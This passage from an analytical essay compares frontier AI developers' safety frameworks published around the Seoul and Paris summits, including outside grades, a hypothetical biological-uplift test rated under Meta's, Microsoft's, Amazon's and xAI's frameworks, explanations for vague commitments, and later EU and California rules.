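The graded assessments also have limits. Stelling and colleagues also reward a company for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good, so a company can score well for thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. The scores for xAI and Nvidia are based on versions from August 2025, not on what the companies had published by the deadline or soon after it.

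The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so its grade for Meta covers Meta's April 2026 framework. Its grades also reflect more than the published frameworks. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu, had published no framework but received a D-, largely because of the rules that Chinese companies must follow.

Tyler Johnston, the head of the Midas Project, published the assessment closest to the deadline. His report card graded the companies' written commitments and, where there was evidence, how they had carried them out. Anthropic received the top grade, a B-. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy, he credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with addressing the deception and autonomy of models as well as misuse. Three groups using different methods put Anthropic first, but none considered its framework close to adequate.

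The assessors disagree more about the companies in the middle of the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a company's wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Small differences between two companies' scores therefore mean little.

A company that adopted the best existing answer to each of SaferAI's criteria would score 51%, while the median score is 18%. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best answer came from outside the five leading developers. Smaller companies may have had good ideas, or they may have found it easy to make promises about models they were unlikely to build soon, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

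### One model under four frameworks

A hypothetical case shows what these differences would mean in practice. A company tests a new model on a hundred people without scientific training. They attempt harmless stand-ins for two of the several stages of making and using a biological weapon, production and preparation for release. Twenty of the fifty people with the model complete the production task, compared with two of the fifty with only the internet. Nobody in either group completes the preparation task, so the model gives beginners substantial but incomplete help.

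Meta would probably rate this model high. In one of its threat scenarios, small groups of low or moderate skill "consistently execute" complex laboratory procedures. Twenty successes in fifty is a large improvement but hardly consistent. Meta must not release a high-risk model, and must restrict it to a core research team and reduce the risk to moderate, but can continue developing it. If forty-five people had succeeded, the model might have reached the critical level even though nobody had completed the weapon. Meta would then have had to pause development while it checked whether the second stage was still an obstacle.

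Microsoft would probably rate the model critical, because it reserves that level for a model that greatly lowers the barriers to an unskilled person "developing and delivering" a known weapon. Removing one of two barriers seems to qualify. A strict reader could object that the model gives no help with delivery, and might then rate it medium and allow its release. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must hold the model back until a new assessment lowers the rating to medium or low. If it cannot get the rating that low, it must pause development as well as deployment.

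Under Amazon's framework, the same model has not reached the threshold because it does not enable a beginner to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Amazon would have to publish information about its tests at launch but would not have to add any safeguard.

xAI's February draft attached no consequence to a trial of this kind. It relied on benchmark scores, and the limits on those were only examples. A model this helpful would probably exceed the example limits with its safeguards off, but it might stay below them if it refused most of the questions.

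| Framework, February 2025 | Likely rating | Release | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | High | Forbidden until the risk is moderate | May continue |
| Microsoft | Critical | Forbidden until the score is medium or low | Must pause if mitigation fails |
| Amazon | Below the threshold | Allowed | May continue |
| xAI (draft) | None | No firm limit | No firm limit |

Meta's and Amazon's frameworks each include eight of METR's nine elements, but under them Meta would have to withhold this model and Amazon could release it that day.

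The practical difference could be smaller, because all four companies could end up selling much the same product. Meta and Microsoft could release the model too if they added filters that brought the successes back down to two, and Amazon might well add similar filters without being obliged to, as it later did for Nova 2.0 Lite. But Meta and Microsoft would have had to build the filters and check the remaining risk before releasing it, while the other two could have skipped both steps.

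### The case for haste

After Magic's policy of July 2024, no signatory published a first framework for about six months. Then six did between 3 and 11 February 2025. The summit plainly determined when these companies published. It is harder to say whether it determined how much thought they put in, since people who have spent nine months on a project also tend to submit it just before the deadline.

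Some of the documents look unfinished. xAI's was a draft, G42 still had to set up its "capability definitions", and Amazon's file name suggests last-minute changes.

Four of the six frameworks also contain errors that a proofreader would have caught. Amazon's includes the phrases "better collective defense will against adversaries" and "the launch of a frontier AI model launch". Microsoft's and Cohere's repeat passages, and xAI's has a misnumbered heading.

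These slips are decent evidence that the companies rushed the final edit. They are much weaker evidence about the thresholds, which the companies must have settled earlier. Similar mistakes also appear in the later texts from Nvidia and xAI, written when no summit was approaching.

Haste most convincingly explains the parts that xAI and G42 themselves described as unfinished. A limit written as "X%" shows that the company had not yet decided on a number. But xAI then took six more months and dropped most of the limits instead of filling them in.

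### Did more time produce better frameworks?

Naver and Magic published their frameworks six to eight months before the deadline. If haste were the main problem, they should have done better than the seven companies that published in or soon after February 2025. In METR's March count, Naver and Magic average 6 elements and the later group averages 6.4. The gap is larger in SaferAI's scores, at 17% for the later group and 10.5% for Naver and Magic. Leaving out xAI and Nvidia, whose scored versions came later, barely changes this.

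The comparison is weak because two companies are a very small sample. Naver and Magic also had fewer earlier frameworks to learn from and did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Extra time might also have helped the later companies. The comparison shows only that publishing early did not guarantee a good framework.

Adding Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the early group would raise its average to 7.8 elements. But METR based its list on what those three frameworks had in common, so they could hardly have scored less than nine.

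Revisions are a better test because they allow each company to be compared with itself. A company that left something vague for lack of time should make it more precise later. Meta partly did so fourteen months after its first framework, when it added figures for some of its cyber tests and a section on loss of control. After a year, Microsoft still had not defined "meaningful" or the thresholds that depend on it, and Amazon seems to have changed nothing.

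Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. Stelling and colleagues compared its February 2025 framework with the version that followed:

| February 2025 version | Next version |
|---|---|
| AI research threshold: speeding up progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Speeding up progress substantially from "historical rates" |
| Two cyber thresholds, with figures | One shared definition |
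| Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Safety cases "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | They "may be updated if deemed necessary" |

A shortage of time cannot explain these changes, because the more precise version had already been written and was then removed. xAI's August revision similarly changed several promises of what the company "would" do into statements of what it "may" do. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves. That may be true, but outsiders can check only the public text.

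### Other explanations for the vagueness

Larger companies did not always write fuller frameworks, even though they have lawyers, auditors and risk managers. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had more of METR's elements than Cohere or Magic, but Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the world, had three, while the much smaller Anthropic had nine. SaferAI's governance scores for Microsoft (24%) and Amazon (22%) were also well below G42's (38%), although established corporations should have an advantage in that area.

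Membership of the Frontier Model Forum fits the scores better. The six members in this group average 8.7 of METR's elements and a SaferAI score of 24%, while the other six companies average 5.3 and 14%. Forum members share advice, but they also build most of the leading models and face more scrutiny, so the scores cannot show which of these matters. G42, the clear exception among non-members, had help from both METR and SaferAI, so good advice may have mattered more than company size.

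Legal caution may explain some of the frameworks' vagueness. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and a broken promise can become evidence in a lawsuit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed public commitments may expose companies to liability. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is "commercially practicable". That qualification reads like a lawyer's addition, and adding it takes more care than leaving it out. No company has published its legal advice, though, so the evidence for this explanation is the style of the documents.

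Several companies cited immature science as a reason their frameworks were not more specific. Meta gave this reason for its lack of figures on uplift, and Microsoft for its qualitative thresholds. The Seoul text, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, also refers to "the evolving state of the science".

SaferAI's scores partly support them. On analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, a company that combined everyone's best answers would still reach only 28%. Nobody seems to have a good method, so the young science is a fair excuse for missing numbers. On governance, the same combination would reach 75%, but the median is 20%, and most of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The young science doesn't excuse this, because banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and technology companies could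 have promised the same without any advance in AI testing.

It also does not explain why Amazon promised to halt deployment but not development. Amazon could have used its existing test for halting deployment to decide when to halt development too.

Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a company that wanted flexibility. It had plenty of time, because its first framework predated the Seoul commitments. In its revision of 4 February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every company with equally dangerous models adopts them.

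This argument has some merit. If one company guards its model weights perfectly but a rival's equally dangerous weights are stolen, the thief still gets a dangerous model, and the careful company's security has protected nobody. But a second stolen model can still add to the harm, for instance if it is better at some step of an attack. And if every company waits for the others, nobody adopts the safeguards. The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do. AGORA's copy shows that companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons. Google DeepMind did give its reasons, but for a promise it might never keep.

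Other companies' frameworks also included comparisons with rivals. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had already created the danger, though it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The next version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could lower standards across companies.

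Flexibility also has a legitimate purpose. A company that commits to a bad test in 2025 may waste effort on it in 2027, or feel pressure to interpret the results so that it can still release its model. Stelling and colleagues therefore distinguish two uses of a framework. A company can use it to develop its own practice, which requires room to experiment, or outsiders can use it to hold the company to account, which requires firm promises. They find that most frameworks suit the first use better. The Seoul commitments also called for the second, since companies had to set thresholds whose breach could be assessed.

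The evidence suggests that haste was a cause of the typing errors, the unfinished parts of xAI's and G42's documents, and perhaps some of Meta's early omissions. It doesn't explain the lasting vagueness well. Immature science and the companies' wish for flexibility are both plausible explanations for the missing numbers, but the wish for flexibility better explains the weak governance and conditional promises. Legal caution would produce much the same wording as a wish for flexibility, so the two can't be told apart from the documents alone.

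### What might have happened without a date

The deadline may also have helped, since some of these companies might otherwise have published nothing. Alaga and colleagues counted thirteen companies that had signalled that they would publish a framework by February 2025, in addition to the three that already had one. Of those thirteen, Naver published in 2024, six published in the nine days around the summit, and the other six had published no framework by METR's count in December 2025. The pressure seems to have ended once the date passed, because only Nvidia published a first framework later.

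The Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that Z.ai had still published nothing, and it urged Mistral to publish a full framework. It made the same recommendation to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. This fits the idea that a public promise with a date made companies publish, but does not prove it. Companies that already wanted a framework had less reason to avoid signing, and signing did not get Z.ai or Mistral to publish a full one.

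Some companies would surely have published frameworks without the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the commitments existed, and Magic published before it signed them. Microsoft and Meta, which had frontier ambitions and many critics, might have followed within a year or two. The case that the deadline mattered is stronger for Amazon, which had described its security many times without setting a capability threshold, and for xAI, whose progress slowed as soon as the summit was over. Without the deadline, those two may not have published even the thin documents they released in February 2025 until a law required them to.

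### The laws that replaced the summit

Two sets of rules later gave companies a stronger reason to revise their frameworks. One is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the passages METR quotes, companies that sign it must define "measurable" tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This resembles the Seoul requirement for thresholds that people can assess, but under the code a public authority, the EU's AI Office, receives the framework.

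Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still unclear. The law requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds but lets the company choose them. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague thresholds, which are hard to violate because nobody can measure whether the company has met them.

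The new rules quickly affected the documents. Microsoft and xAI both referred to the rules in their next revisions, and in December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its older, voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

The laws have produced longer frameworks more reliably than firmer ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies fell short of the EU code on measurable thresholds, clear triggers for mitigations and independent oversight. By July 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but it judged that these had "weak teeth". Over the same period, the first four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally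 if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026 and published a long explanation. The explanation makes the change easier to judge, but Anthropic now has one fewer enforceable promise.
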